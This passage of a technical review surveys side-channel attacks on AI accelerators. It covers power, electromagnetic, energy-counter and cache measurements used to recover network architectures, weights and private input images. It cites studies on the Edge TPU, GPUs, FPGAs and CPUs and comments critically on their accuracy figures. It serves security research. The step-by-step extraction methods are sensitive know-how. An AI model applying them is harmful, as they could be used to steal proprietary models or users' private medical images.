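# Power and cache side-channel attacks on AI accelerators

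## What an AI accelerator can reveal, and to whom

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a circuit configured on a chip, that speeds up the arithmetic of neural networks. Like every digital circuit, it draws a current that varies with what it computes, gives off weak radio waves, takes a measurable time for each step, and leaves traces in any memory it shares with other programs. A side-channel attack uses these by-products, instead of the device's intended output, to learn a secret. The secret may be the network's design, the numbers it learned in training, or the picture a user has just submitted. Papers on such attacks began to appear in 2018 and took most of their methods from earlier research on smartcards and other cryptographic devices.

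### The arithmetic and the chips

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units, or neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (a number fixed during training), adds up the products, adds one more trained number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, write this as

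y = Activation(Σ (weight · x) + bias)

where x stands for the inputs and y for the output.

In its simplest form, the hardware computes the sum one product at a time. It multiplies an input by its weight, adds the product to a running total, and then does the same with the next input. Each step is a multiply-accumulate operation, and the running total is the partial sum. For a neuron with inputs 3, 2 and 1 and weights 5, −4 and 2, the partial sums are 15, then 15 − 8 = 7, then 7 + 2 = 9. The network never outputs these intermediate numbers, but they are useful to an attacker because the 15 depends on only one weight and the 7 on only two. An attacker who knows that the first input was 3, and who can detect even a faint sign of the number 15, can test guesses about the first weight without knowing any of the others.

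In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image recognition, a small grid of weights (a kernel) slides across the image, so each result depends on a small patch of pixels. Software libraries commonly compute both kinds of layer as large matrix multiplications, using a single routine called general matrix multiplication (GEMM). Most of the attacks concern inference, when a trained network processes new data. The weights stay fixed during inference while the inputs change, so an attacker can observe computations that use the same weights thousands of times.

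Chips differ mainly in how many of these steps they carry out at once. A microcontroller, the small processor in a fitness band or a sensor, performs them more or less in sequence. A CPU, the general-purpose processor of a laptop or server, performs several at a time. A GPU (graphics processing unit) runs thousands in parallel. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, so a designer can lay out as many multipliers and adders as a particular network needs. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and many similar products are built around a systolic array, a grid of processing elements through which weights and inputs move in step. Only GPUs, FPGA designs and TPU-type chips count as accelerators here. The report also covers microcontrollers and CPUs, both for contrast and because researchers tried many of the attacks on them first.

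*SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's review of attempts to copy networks from hardware and of defences against them, found that 64% of the published work dealt with serial execution, although most accelerators in use are parallel. On a serial chip, a reading at a given instant reflects roughly one operation. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) built and attacked an FPGA design that performs up to 1,024 additions in parallel, so a reading of its power mixes all of them.

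Most networks are too large for the memory on the chip, so the accelerator keeps the weights and intermediate results in separate memory chips. It fetches them over a bus, a set of wires that somebody with access to the board may be able to monitor. Encryption hides the values that cross the bus, but does not by itself hide which addresses the accelerator reads and writes, or when. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that this pattern is enough to infer a network's structure.

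### Three secrets

In *SoK*, a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) list three things an adversary may want: the architecture (the number, types, sizes and connections of the layers), the weights and biases, and the inputs.

Attackers often need a network's architecture to recover the other two secrets, though it may seem the least valuable of the three because many companies build on published designs. In the table that Horváth and colleagues compiled, every method of recovering weights either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already has it. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) adds that an attacker who wants to imitate a network by querying it and training a substitute must choose an architecture for the substitute, and each wrong choice can waste hours or days of training.

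The weights are the valuable result of training, and an attacker may have reason to steal them rather than train a similar network. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) notes that the attacker may not have the training data, and that modern designs have so many settings to tune that arriving at the same ones is very hard. It also points out that the weights of a network trained on medical records may contain confidential information.

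An attack that recovers inputs harms the user rather than the owner of the network. *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018) describes a service that receives encrypted medical images and decrypts them only inside the inference engine. The engine has to compute on the decrypted pixels, so its power draw can reveal information about them.

### Why computing draws a readable current

The idea that a chip's physical behaviour can reveal its data comes from cryptography. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes over its calculations can be enough to find its secret key. Two years later Kocher (1998) announced that power consumption could also reveal the key, and that he and his colleagues did not believe any smartcard on the market was immune. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun set out the methods in full in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999). They objected that designers assumed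 secrets would be handled in a closed and reliable environment, while real chips leak information about the operations they perform.

The physics is simple in outline. A digital circuit consists of transistors that act as switches under the control of a voltage. To change a bit from 0 to 1 or back, the circuit must move electric charge onto or off the gates of further transistors, and moving charge is a current. A bit that keeps its value needs almost none. Engineers usually write the power spent on switching as

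P = α · C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it takes to switch it), V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the activity factor, the share of the circuit that switches in a given cycle. The chip's design and settings largely fix C, V and f. The activity factor depends on the data.

Suppose the neuron from the earlier example writes its partial sums one after another into a four-bit register that starts at 0000. The sums 15, 7 and 9 are 1111, 0111 and 1001 in binary, so the register flips four bits, then one, then three. If the first weight were 4 instead of 5, the sums would be 12, 4 and 6, or 1100, 0100 and 0110, and the register would flip two bits, then one, then one. The two weights therefore produce different sequences of current pulses.

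The Hamming distance between two successive values is the number of bits that differ, and the Hamming weight of a single value is the number of 1 bits in it. Both serve as leakage models, rules that predict the size of the signal from the data. Batina and her co-authors explain in an earlier version of their paper, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), that attackers commonly use the Hamming weight for microcontrollers and the Hamming distance for FPGAs, GPUs and custom chips. On many microcontrollers the data lines return to a fixed state between values, so the number of bits that flip is close to the number of 1s. In an FPGA pipeline each new value overwrites the previous one, so an attacker has to model both values. Dubey and colleagues targeted the registers in their design because registers consume much more power than the logic between them.

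*Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) stresses that a power measurement carries information about both the operations and the data. This is why the same kind of recording can serve different attacks. The coarse shape of a trace (a recording of power or emission over time) shows where one layer ends and the next begins, which helps an attacker infer the architecture. Weights and inputs show up only as small differences in the trace's height, which an attacker usually has to separate from noise by averaging or correlating many traces.

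### Ways of taking the reading

The classic method requires soldering. *Differential Power Analysis* describes a small resistor, for instance 50 ohms, placed in series with the power or ground line. The voltage across the resistor divided by its resistance gives the current. This voltage can be very small. On the board that Wei and colleagues used, it was a few millivolts, about the same as the noise, so they had to use an amplified version. Their oscilloscope took 2.5 billion samples a second.

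Moving charge also produces a magnetic field, which a small antenna can pick up without any change to the circuit. A probe held close to the chip can pick up one region of it more strongly than others. Batina and colleagues removed the packaging from their chips to get a clean signal, though they say better antennas would make this unnecessary. Maia, Xiao and colleagues measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable with a three-dollar induction sensor.

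An attacker can take some power readings without physical contact. Cloud operators may let several customers place circuits on one FPGA. These circuits have separate data wires but share a power supply. When one circuit draws a burst of current, the voltage dips slightly across the chip, which slows the logic gates. A customer can therefore roughly measure the voltage using only ordinary logic, by building a chain of gates and recording how far a signal travels along it in each clock cycle.

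Many processors also keep a running count of the energy they have used, which system software reads to manage heat and battery life. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of monitoring interface among the ways researchers have carried out power attacks remotely. But Intel's counter updates only about once a millisecond, so each reading combines the energy used by a vast number of operations. Wei and colleagues' oscilloscope would have taken two and a half million samples in that time.

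Caches give a different kind of signal, which reveals the memory addresses a program uses but not the values stored there. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Programs that share one can slow each other down by pushing out each other's data, so a program that times its own memory accesses can work out which parts of the cache another program has just used.

### Who is in a position to attack

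A passive attacker only observes the device in normal operation. An active attacker disturbs it, for instance by lowering its voltage until it makes mistakes. An attacker who chooses the inputs is still passive because, as Méndez Real and Salvador argue, sending a picture to an image classifier is a normal and authorised use. Wei and colleagues use the terms differently. They call an attacker "passive" if they can only eavesdrop, and "active" if they have previously run inputs of their own choice through the accelerator. Both are passive as the term is used in this report.

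What an attacker can measure depends mainly on where the machine is. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, distinguish devices at the edge of the network, such as cameras, drones and cars, from shared servers in the cloud. The buyer of a camera can open it, attach probes and take as long as they like. A cloud customer normally cannot touch the hardware and is limited to what can be measured through software: cache timings, sensor circuits and energy counters. Insiders fall between these two cases. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine, and Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who works for the company hosting the accelerator or helped to design it. An attack that needs a probe near the chip is therefore a serious threat to products sold in shops, but much less of a threat to a locked data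 centre unless the operator's staff are under suspicion.

Preparation also matters. In a profiled attack, the adversary first runs known networks or inputs on a copy of the device that they fully control and records the leakage from each. They then look for the recording that most closely matches the leakage from the real target. An unprofiled attack needs no copy and relies instead on a leakage model such as the Hamming distance. Lee and colleagues note that profiling takes effort beforehand but requires far fewer measurements of the victim, sometimes so few that the attacker can work in real time and without controlling the inputs. An attacker can buy a copy of a mass-produced chip, but obtaining a copy of a custom accelerator that never leaves its owner's premises may be the hardest part of the attack.

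### What the 2020 survey took as settled

*Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, a survey by Tajik and Ganji (2020, revised February 2021), lists three assets on an AI accelerator that are worth protecting against physical attack. The first is the training data, which may be sensitive, like fingerprints stored on a phone, or just expensive to collect. The second is the trained network, including its structure and parameters. For example, a competitor could buy a self-driving car and have unlimited time to extract the network from its accelerator. The third is the correctness of the output, which an attacker may want to spoil. The survey does not list inference inputs separately. It cites Wei and colleagues to support including training data, but Wei and colleagues state that they set out to recover the picture being processed, not samples from the training set.

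The more original part of their discussion is a comparison with cryptography. In a cryptographic chip, usually only the key is secret. Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule, says the system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything else about it. With a neural network, the structure is also secret. The standard for a successful attack differs too, because a network with slightly wrong weights may still give the same answers, while a key with one wrong bit is useless. Potluri and Koushanfar similarly distinguish exact from approximate extraction. They further distinguish approximate copies that do well on the sort of data the original was made for from those that agree with the original on any input, which is a much stricter requirement.

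This tolerance for error favours the attacker, but other differences from cryptography do not, and Lee and colleagues give the main ones. A network's weights fill a large memory, while a key has only 128 or 256 bits. An accelerator usually runs without data-dependent branches, so its timing reveals little beyond the length of each layer. There is also no standard network whose steps the attacker could look up and simulate, as there is with a standard cipher. Only measurements on real hardware can show whether these differences favour the attacker or the defender overall.

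Tajik and Ganji devote only one sentence to whether anyone had made such measurements. They write that passive attacks on AI accelerators, "such as power analysis and cache attacks", have been "discussed extensively in the literature", and cite five quite different works before turning to faults.

| Study | Signal | Device | Secret | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2018) | Power | FPGA accelerator | Input image | Physical, as an insider with a measuring circuit or a hidden monitor |
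| Hua and colleagues (2018) | Addresses and timing of memory traffic | Accelerator for convolutional networks | Architecture; information on weights if the chip skips zeros | Sends inputs and watches the traffic to external memory |
| Batina and colleagues (2019) | Electromagnetic emission and timing | Two microcontrollers, 8-bit and 32-bit | Architecture and weights | Physical, with the chip's packaging removed |
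| Yan and colleagues (2020) | Cache timing | CPU | Architecture | A program on the same processor chip |
| Dubey and colleagues (2020) | Power | FPGA accelerator | Weights and biases | Physical, or a remote power monitor |

Only three of the five cited papers concern an accelerator, and one of those, by Dubey and colleagues, mainly presents a defence, with an attack to show the need for it. Batina and colleagues measured microcontrollers, a limitation that Dubey and colleagues pointed out when they moved to parallel hardware. Yan and colleagues attacked CPUs because large cloud services were running much of their inference on them at the time. Theirs is the only cache attack of the five, so the citation includes no cache attack on an AI accelerator. None of the five papers took its signal from a GPU.

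The word "extensively" was therefore too strong when Tajik and Ganji used it, though it fits better now. The table of physical attacks that Horváth and colleagues published in 2024 has 27 entries: thirteen on FPGAs, eight on CPUs (which they take to include microcontrollers) and six on GPUs. The earliest GPU attack in the table dates from 2020.

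## Reading a network's layers from power and electromagnetic traces

An attacker can often start working out a network's architecture from a single trace, because on most chips each layer has its own duration, rhythm and power level. This direct reading of a trace is called simple power analysis. It does not reveal the weights; recovering those requires the statistical methods that Batina and colleagues used.

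### Why layers look different

The amount of arithmetic in a layer largely determines how long it takes. Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, count the operations in a convolutional layer as

operations = (C_in · K²) · (C_out · H · W) · B

Here C_in is the number of input channels (one for a greyscale picture, three for colour), K the width of each kernel in pixels, C_out the number of kernels, H and W the height and width of the output, and B the batch size, or how many pictures the network processes together. The output's height and width depend on two further settings, the stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step) and the padding (the number of blank pixels the layer adds at each edge).

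Suppose a layer applies 20 kernels to a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, with a stride of one and no padding. Kernels of 3 by 3 pixels produce a 26-by-26 output and need 121,680 multiplications. Kernels of 5 by 5 need 288,000, and kernels of 7 by 7 need 474,320. With a stride of two, the 5-by-5 kernels produce a 12-by-12 output and need only 72,000. On a chip that performs a fixed number of multiplications per cycle, a layer that needs more of them takes longer to run.

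Duration alone doesn't always reveal a layer's configuration, however. The layer with a stride of two would again need 288,000 multiplications if it had 80 kernels instead of 20. Attackers therefore also use the finer pattern within each layer's trace.

In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay recorded such patterns on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. They configured its smallest version on an FPGA board made for side-channel measurements. Convolutional layers produced distinct, evenly spaced peaks, while fully connected layers produced a continuous run of finer ones. A pooling layer, which shrinks an image by replacing each small patch with its average or maximum, used so little power that they needed electronic filters to separate its signal from the noise. Larger kernels widened a convolution's peaks. More padding added peaks without widening them, and a larger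 stride shortened the layer's running time.

Parallel hardware makes individual values hard to read, but here it helped the attackers count a layer's kernels and outputs. This version of NVDLA runs up to eight kernels at once, so a layer with 20 kernels appeared as three bursts, of eight, eight and four. Each active kernel adds to the power, so the height of the last burst indicated how many kernels it contained. A fully connected layer with 500 outputs produced 62 long peaks, each for eight outputs, and a smaller one for the remaining four.

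Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, explain that a GPU spreads each step, such as a convolution or an activation function, over many cores and starts the next step only when all of them have finished. The cores idle briefly in between, and the sharp drop in current also separates the steps. Maia and colleagues found that the signal on the power cable depended on the kind of operation and the size of the data, but not on the numbers in the data, so it could reveal the layers but not the weights or inputs. They needed batches large enough to keep the cores busy, typically 64 to 96 pictures for networks of the size used on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

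### From a trace to a list of layers

Reading layers this way is a profiled attack, which relies on reference patterns, or templates, taken from known layers. An attacker can use these to train a classifier in advance. Maia and colleagues trained a neural network to label each sample of the signal with a type of step. They then merged neighbouring samples with the same label into segments and used further networks to estimate each segment's settings from its duration and its average height at several points.

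Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, compare the templates with the trace directly. They slide each template along the victim's trace one sample at a time and calculate Pearson's correlation coefficient at every position:

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²)

where tᵢ is a sample of the template, vᵢ the matching sample of the victim's trace, and t̄ and v̄ their averages. The result is 1 if the two curves rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The highest value across all templates and positions identifies both the layer's settings and the point where it begins.

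Misidentifying one layer can lead an attacker to misidentify the next, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Kurian and colleagues placed the same pooling layer after a convolution with 8 kernels and after one with 32. The pooling layer's traces were very different because it had four times as many channels to process in the second case. An attacker who got the convolution wrong would therefore compare the pooling layer's trace with the wrong templates.

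With the formula from *DeepTheft*, such an error can carry over from one layer to the next. Gao and colleagues estimate a layer's total operations from its segment and divide by the other quantities to find the number of kernels. If the attacker believes that the previous layer had 64 kernels when it had 128, C_in is half its true value, so the kernel count for the current layer is double its true value. The count for the next layer is then half its true value, and the errors keep alternating through the network.

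The same dependence can also expose mistakes. Maia and colleagues first estimated each setting separately, then searched for the closest set of whole numbers that made every layer's output fit the next layer's input.

### An unfamiliar network on Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, a small Google chip for cameras and similar devices, rather than the large TPUs in Google's data centres. Google makes the compiler available but has not disclosed the chip's internal design or instruction set, so the researchers had to work out even its clock rate from measurements. They removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, which carries the chip, and moved a probe over the surface in a 10 by 10 grid. A strong signal at 500 MHz suggested the clock rate, and they left the probe where that signal was strongest. At that clock rate, a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers would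 perform about four trillion operations a second, which agrees with the chip's advertised performance.

They then listed 5,528 forms a single layer could take, made up of 432 kinds of convolution, 48 kinds of depthwise convolution (which filters each channel separately), 48 kinds of pooling and 5,000 kinds of fully connected layer. The forms varied in layer type, number and size of kernels or number of neurons, stride, padding, activation function and pooling type.

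A classifier trained in advance would have to recognise each possible second layer behind each possible first layer. Kurian and colleagues put that at about 25 million cases, and every further layer multiplies the number again. They avoided this by recording templates during the attack:

1. Run every candidate for the first layer and keep the one that best matches the beginning of the victim's trace.
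2. Build a new set of networks that all begin with this layer and differ only in the second, then choose again.
3. Continue until fewer than about 5,000 samples of the victim's trace remain after the last layer.

The number of candidates now grows in proportion to the number of layers. One trace per template was enough, but each layer still took about three hours. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 take three and a half days and the 242 layers of EfficientDet-Lite0 take about a month.

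The attacker in this scenario can hold a probe over the chip, load their own networks onto the board and give the victim network random inputs of a known size. They do not need administrator rights or access to the victim network's outputs.

The researchers tested the attack on 18 networks that Google's Coral site offers for the chip, for tasks from image classification to estimating a person's pose. They recovered every layer setting in 14 of them, including MobileNet V3 and Inception V3. Each network's score falls with the number of corrections needed to turn the recovered list of settings into the true one, relative to the length of the list. The average score was 99.91%, and the lowest was 99.4%, for ResNet-50. In MobileNet V2, the attack got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. Kurian and colleagues report that mistakes did not affect the recovery of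 later layers, but the errors were so small that the tests give little indication of how a large error in an early layer would affect the rest.

The 99.91% accuracy that Kurian and colleagues reported refers only to layer settings. Their university, NC State, wrote in its press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". A reader could easily take this to mean that the copy gives the same answers as the original 99.91% of the time. Kurian and colleagues did not try to extract the weights, and they list this among the attack's limitations. An attacker who has only the layer settings still has to train the network.

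A rebuilt network may perform about as well as the original if the attacker has suitable training data. Maia and colleagues rebuilt seven networks from GPU signals and trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. The rebuilt ResNet-101 classified 91.9% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original. But both networks had the same training data, which a real attacker may not have.

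The 99.91% figure also doesn't cover all the connections between layers. Seventeen of the 18 networks contain junctions that add or join the outputs of two earlier layers. The trace reveals the junction, and one input comes from the layer just before it, but the other could come from any earlier layer. For additions, Kurian and colleagues propose setting the weights of candidate layers to zero and watching for a weaker signal. The attacker would have to interfere with the victim network to do this, perhaps by fault injection, so the attack would no longer be purely passive. The method does not work for joins. In their tests, they assumed that the attacker had guessed the connections correctly, though they also showed that a wrong guess does not change the pattern of the following layer.

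### A power cable, an energy counter and a shared chip

The GPU attack by Maia and colleagues needs much less equipment. The attacker places the sensor within a few millimetres of the power cable and submits one batch of images. The attacker runs no software on the victim's machine but must know the image size, and also the batch size to recover each layer's settings. Maia and colleagues trained their classifier on 500 networks, some random and others based on the published VGG and ResNet designs. They then tested it on 64 more networks, the longest with 514 steps, and recovered the whole sequence of steps without a mistake in 40 of them.

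Gao and colleagues measured power without a probe, using the Intel processor's own energy counter. Their program read the counter from inside a container, an isolated environment that cloud services use to separate customers' software, while the victim network ran in another container on the same processor. The counter gave only one reading per millisecond, but the network processed between 64 and 256 pictures at a time, so an average layer lasted about a second. Some small layers still covered only one or two readings. To find the boundaries between layers, they combined two kinds of neural network, one suited to analyzing the shape of a curve and the other to analyzing its order in time.

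Yan and colleagues had earlier recovered architectures on shared CPUs through the cache. *DeepTheft* showed that they could also be recovered through the energy counter, provided the attacker could read it. Linux already hid the counter from ordinary users, but Docker, a widely used container system, still let programs inside a container read it. Gao and colleagues reported this to Docker's security team in July 2023, and the team scheduled a fix for that September. Some types of virtual machine on Amazon's cloud also allowed access to the counter. On one of these, Gao and colleagues recorded a trace similar in shape to their laboratory recording.

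In the attacks described so far, the layers run one after another. A dataflow accelerator on an FPGA gives each layer its own circuit, and all the circuits work at the same time on different images, so the trace can't be divided into successive layers. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the folding, which determines how many processing elements share a layer's work, and the number of bits in each value. The trace contained a repeating pattern that became more frequent as the number of parallel elements grew.

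One attack used a voltage sensor on the same FPGA as the accelerator to distinguish eight versions of the design, which combined four levels of folding with bit widths of four or six. The attacker already knew the network, which had five layers and recognised handwritten digits. Folding and bit width matter to someone who wants the weights, even though they aren't part of the network's architecture, because they determine which calculations happen together and what the values look like. From a single trace, the attack identified the two properties with more than 95% accuracy in under half a second. With an average of four traces, it was almost always right.

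| Study | Device | Attacker's access | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Probe over the chip; can load networks | 18 tested; 5,528 candidates for each layer | 99.91% of layer settings |
| Gupta and colleagues | NVDLA on an FPGA | Power measurement on the board | LeNet tested; about 40 small networks for training | 95% to 100%, depending on the setting |
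| Lomet and colleagues | Dataflow accelerator on an FPGA | Sensor circuit on the same FPGA | One known network in eight hardware versions | Over 95% for folding and bit width |
| Maia and colleagues | Nvidia GPUs | Sensor beside the power cable | 500 for training, 64 tested | All steps correct in 40 of 64 |
| Gao and colleagues | Intel CPU | Program in another container | 10,000 for training, 1,152 tested | 99.75% for structure, 99.60% for settings |

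### What the accuracy figures count

The percentages in the table measure different tasks, the easiest of which is choosing from a short list. Gupta and colleagues used a separate classifier for most settings, usually with two to five possible values for each. A random guess between average and maximum pooling, for instance, would be right half the time, and their classifier was right 95% of the time on LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits. Lomet and colleagues' attacker chose among eight versions of an accelerator for a known network. On the Edge TPU, a random guess at one layer would be right once in 5,528 attempts.

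Even if an attacker can infer each setting with high accuracy, they may still get some of a whole network's settings wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested their classifiers on LeNet's first convolutional and pooling layers. Based on their figures, if the errors were independent, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of getting all seven settings of this pair of layers right from one trace. For a network with ten such pairs, the chance would fall to about 36%. An attacker can repeat the measurement to remove random errors, but not errors that recur every time. Gupta and colleagues expect the method to work on larger networks because these use the same kinds of layer, but they did not test it on one.

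Maia and colleagues' classifier labelled 96.8% of the signal's samples correctly, but about three quarters of the samples came from convolutions, which take the most time and are the easiest to recognise. Of the samples it labelled as average pooling, only 37% were correct. Mislabelling a few short steps barely changes the overall percentage, but it is enough to make the recovered architecture wrong.

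Maia and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both tested networks that their classifiers had not seen in training, which is harder than recognizing a familiar one. But the new networks came from the same families or the same random generators as the training networks, and the attacks relied on common design habits. Gao and colleagues assumed that the number of kernels was always a power of two and rounded their estimates accordingly, so a layer with 96 kernels would come out as 128. Kurian and colleagues' list of candidates also includes only powers of two, from 8 to 2,048. It would need more entries to recover the standard design of MobileNet V2, which has layers with 24 and 96 kernels. Kurian and colleagues say that an attacker can extend the list, but each addition requires recording more templates.

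Knowing the device matters at least as much as knowing the likely networks. When Gao and colleagues applied their trained classifiers to a different Intel processor, the score for structure fell from 99.75% to 59.83%. They brought it back to 97.55% by recording traces of 100 architectures on the new processor. Maia and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left the victim's GPU model out of the training data. Accuracy ranged from 61% for an older card to 94% for one with closely related cards in the training set. Training on one GTX 1080 and attacking another worked almost as well as using the same card for both.

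Other workloads on the machine also interfere. In *DeepTheft*, an ordinary web server running in a third container lowered the structure score from 98.13% to 94.77%, and a heavy artificial load lowered it to 46.71%. Averaging several traces recovered part of the loss caused by the web server. Interference on a busy cloud machine may fall anywhere between these two levels.

None of the five studies tested a transformer, the design behind current language models. *Energon* (2025) attacks transformers using power and temperature readings that an ordinary user of a shared GPU can obtain. The attack identified the model's family with an average accuracy of over 89% and its layer and attention settings with 100%, even when other programs were running. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), Arefin and Serwadda had earlier used power logs from Nvidia's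 monitoring tool to classify convolutional networks. *Kraken* (2026) extends electromagnetic measurements to a language model, taking them at a distance from the chip. As with the eight FPGA designs, the percentages in *Energon* are for classification, so they do not measure the chance of reconstructing a transformer whose design is missing from the attacker's list.

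## Recovering private inputs from power use

Recovering a network's input image requires detecting much smaller differences in power use than those between layers. Most published attacks target the first convolutional layer because it works on the raw pixels and combines only a few of them at a time.

### How pixels affect the power

Many FPGA accelerators pass the input image through a line buffer, a chain of registers that holds the most recent rows. Each clock cycle, one pixel enters and pushes the others along. With a 3×3 kernel, the buffer holds three rows, and each cycle the hardware multiplies the nine pixels under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds the products. The pixels enter row by row, so an attacker who knows the image's width can work out which pixel arrives in each cycle. For example, in an image 28 pixels wide, the 100th pixel to arrive is the 16th in the fourth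 row.

When the kernel passes over a black area, where every pixel is 0, all nine positions stay at 0 from one cycle to the next, so almost nothing switches. When a white pixel arrives, with the value 255 (11111111 in binary), eight bits flip where it enters, the sum changes, and more bits flip in the following cycles as the pixel moves across the window. The power therefore rises where the image changes and stays low where it is uniform. Wei and colleagues simulated four versions of such a circuit, and in each, the convolution arithmetic accounted for more than 80% of the power, so the rest of the circuit does little to obscure the pattern.

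### Silhouettes and pixel values

Wei and colleagues tried two attacks on an accelerator for a binarized network, in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the hardware only adds or subtracts pixels. They ran the accelerator on a Spartan-6 FPGA, on a board made for power measurements, and gave it handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. In both attacks, the attacker knows the network's structure and the image size but not the weights.

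The chip's power wiring behaves rather like a capacitor, so the current from one cycle is still dying away during the next. The researchers therefore had to separate the cycles before comparing them. They fitted a charging and discharging curve to each cycle and subtracted the curve's tail from the cycles that followed.

An attacker who can only eavesdrop then sorts the cycles by power. Power clusters at low values in cycles that process the background and varies widely in those that process part of the digit. The attacker finds the power level at which the number of cycles drops most sharply and treats every cycle below it as background, which leaves a silhouette of the digit. This takes one trace and about 12 seconds.

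Wei and colleagues tested the silhouettes with a separate classifier that was 99.2% accurate on ordinary digits. It recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes from a network with 3-by-3 kernels, but only 64.6% of those from a network with 5-by-5 kernels. A cycle shows low power use only if the whole window is background, so every stroke comes out too thick, and a larger kernel makes this worse. A 1 could look like an 8.

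They also report that, with the smaller kernel, the attack correctly labelled 86.2% of pixels as background or foreground. This figure is less informative because most of a digit image is black. In one test, when they raised the threshold until the attack lost many of the strokes, the share of correct pixels fell only from about 85.6% to 83.3%, although the classifier recognised far fewer digits.

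The second attacker has run known images through the accelerator beforehand, which makes this a profiled attack, and tries to recover the value of every pixel. The power in each cycle depends on 12 pixels: the nine now under the kernel and the three that have just left it. Each pixel can take 256 values, so there are 2⁹⁶ possible combinations, far too many to test. Wei and colleagues built a lookup table from 300 known images. For each patch of 12 pixels, it lists nine power readings, one for each of nine kernels. The kernels have different weights, so their readings for the same patch differ, and together the readings narrow down what the patch could be. Many patches usually still fit, so the attacker chooses those whose pixels best match where neighbouring patches overlap.

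On 200 other digits, the recovered pixels were off by an average of 1.65 on the scale from 0 to 255. The classifier recognised 89.8% of the recovered images, or 79% with the larger kernel. Most of this success came from comparing neighbouring patches. When Wei and colleagues averaged the candidates instead, the error rose only to 2.98, but recognition fell to 15%, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing.

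The researchers also tried both attacks on a single mammogram, using the lookup table they had made from digits. The silhouette attack recovered the outline of the breast, and the lookup-table attack also recovered how the tissue gets lighter towards the centre. This suggests the table can work on other kinds of image, though a mammogram has the same plain background as a digit. The researchers expected the silhouette attack to fail on cluttered backgrounds, and they expected neither attack to work directly on GPUs or TPUs, which don't use line buffers.

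### A sensor on the same chip

Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, replaced the oscilloscope with a delay sensor made from ordinary logic on the victim's own FPGA. They again attacked a binarized network with a line buffer and gave it MNIST digits. The sensor took one reading per clock cycle, so each run produced 784 readings, one per pixel.

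The readings were so noisy that the researchers had to run the same image thousands of times and average the results. They then filtered out slow drifts in the voltage, used a threshold to separate the digit from the background, and removed stray pixels with denoising software. Like Wei and colleagues' eavesdropper attack, this recovers a silhouette rather than the original pixel values.

Moini and colleagues compared the recovered images with the originals using the same correlation coefficient that Kurian and colleagues later used for traces. The correlation reached 0.79 on one Xilinx board and 0.74 on another after 3,000 runs, and 0.72 on an FPGA rented from Amazon's cloud after 6,000 runs. On the first board, a person could recognise the digit after about 200 runs.

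In these tests the sensor was right beside the accelerator, but in the extended study a sensor on the opposite side of the chip still produced a recognisable digit, with a correlation of 0.66 on the first board and 0.55 on Amazon's. Méndez Real and Salvador, who reviewed an earlier version of the work, had understood close placement to be a requirement. The image also became clearer when the researchers switched on 50,000 small oscillators to add load to the power supply. This makes the attack no longer purely passive, because the load also disturbs the victim's voltage.

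Plain black backgrounds made the task easier. When Moini and colleagues changed the background from 0 to 1, an invisible difference, the correlation on the first board fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Both backgrounds are uniform, so neither changes more than the other from cycle to cycle. Power use therefore probably depends on the pixels' values as well as the changes between them. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the attack recovered outlines but no textures.

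The repeated images did not have to be identical. Random changes to the lowest bit of each pixel, which imitate camera noise, usually lowered the correlation only slightly. A security camera pointed at an unchanging scene might therefore give the attacker enough repetitions, but a patient's scan processed only once would not.

### Generating the input from one trace

A neural network can learn from examples how traces relate to inputs, so the attacker no longer needs to know how pixels move through the circuit. Meyers's doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026), presents two such attacks: *Power2Picture* (Huegle, Gotthard and colleagues, 2023) and *Talking Traces* (Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori, 2026), which targets speech.

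*Power2Picture* uses a generator, a network that turns a power trace into an image. During training, the attacker runs known images through a copy of the accelerator and adjusts the generator to reduce two errors. The first is the difference between the original and generated pixels. The second is the difference in how brightness changes from each pixel to the next, and reducing it helps the generator draw sharp edges.

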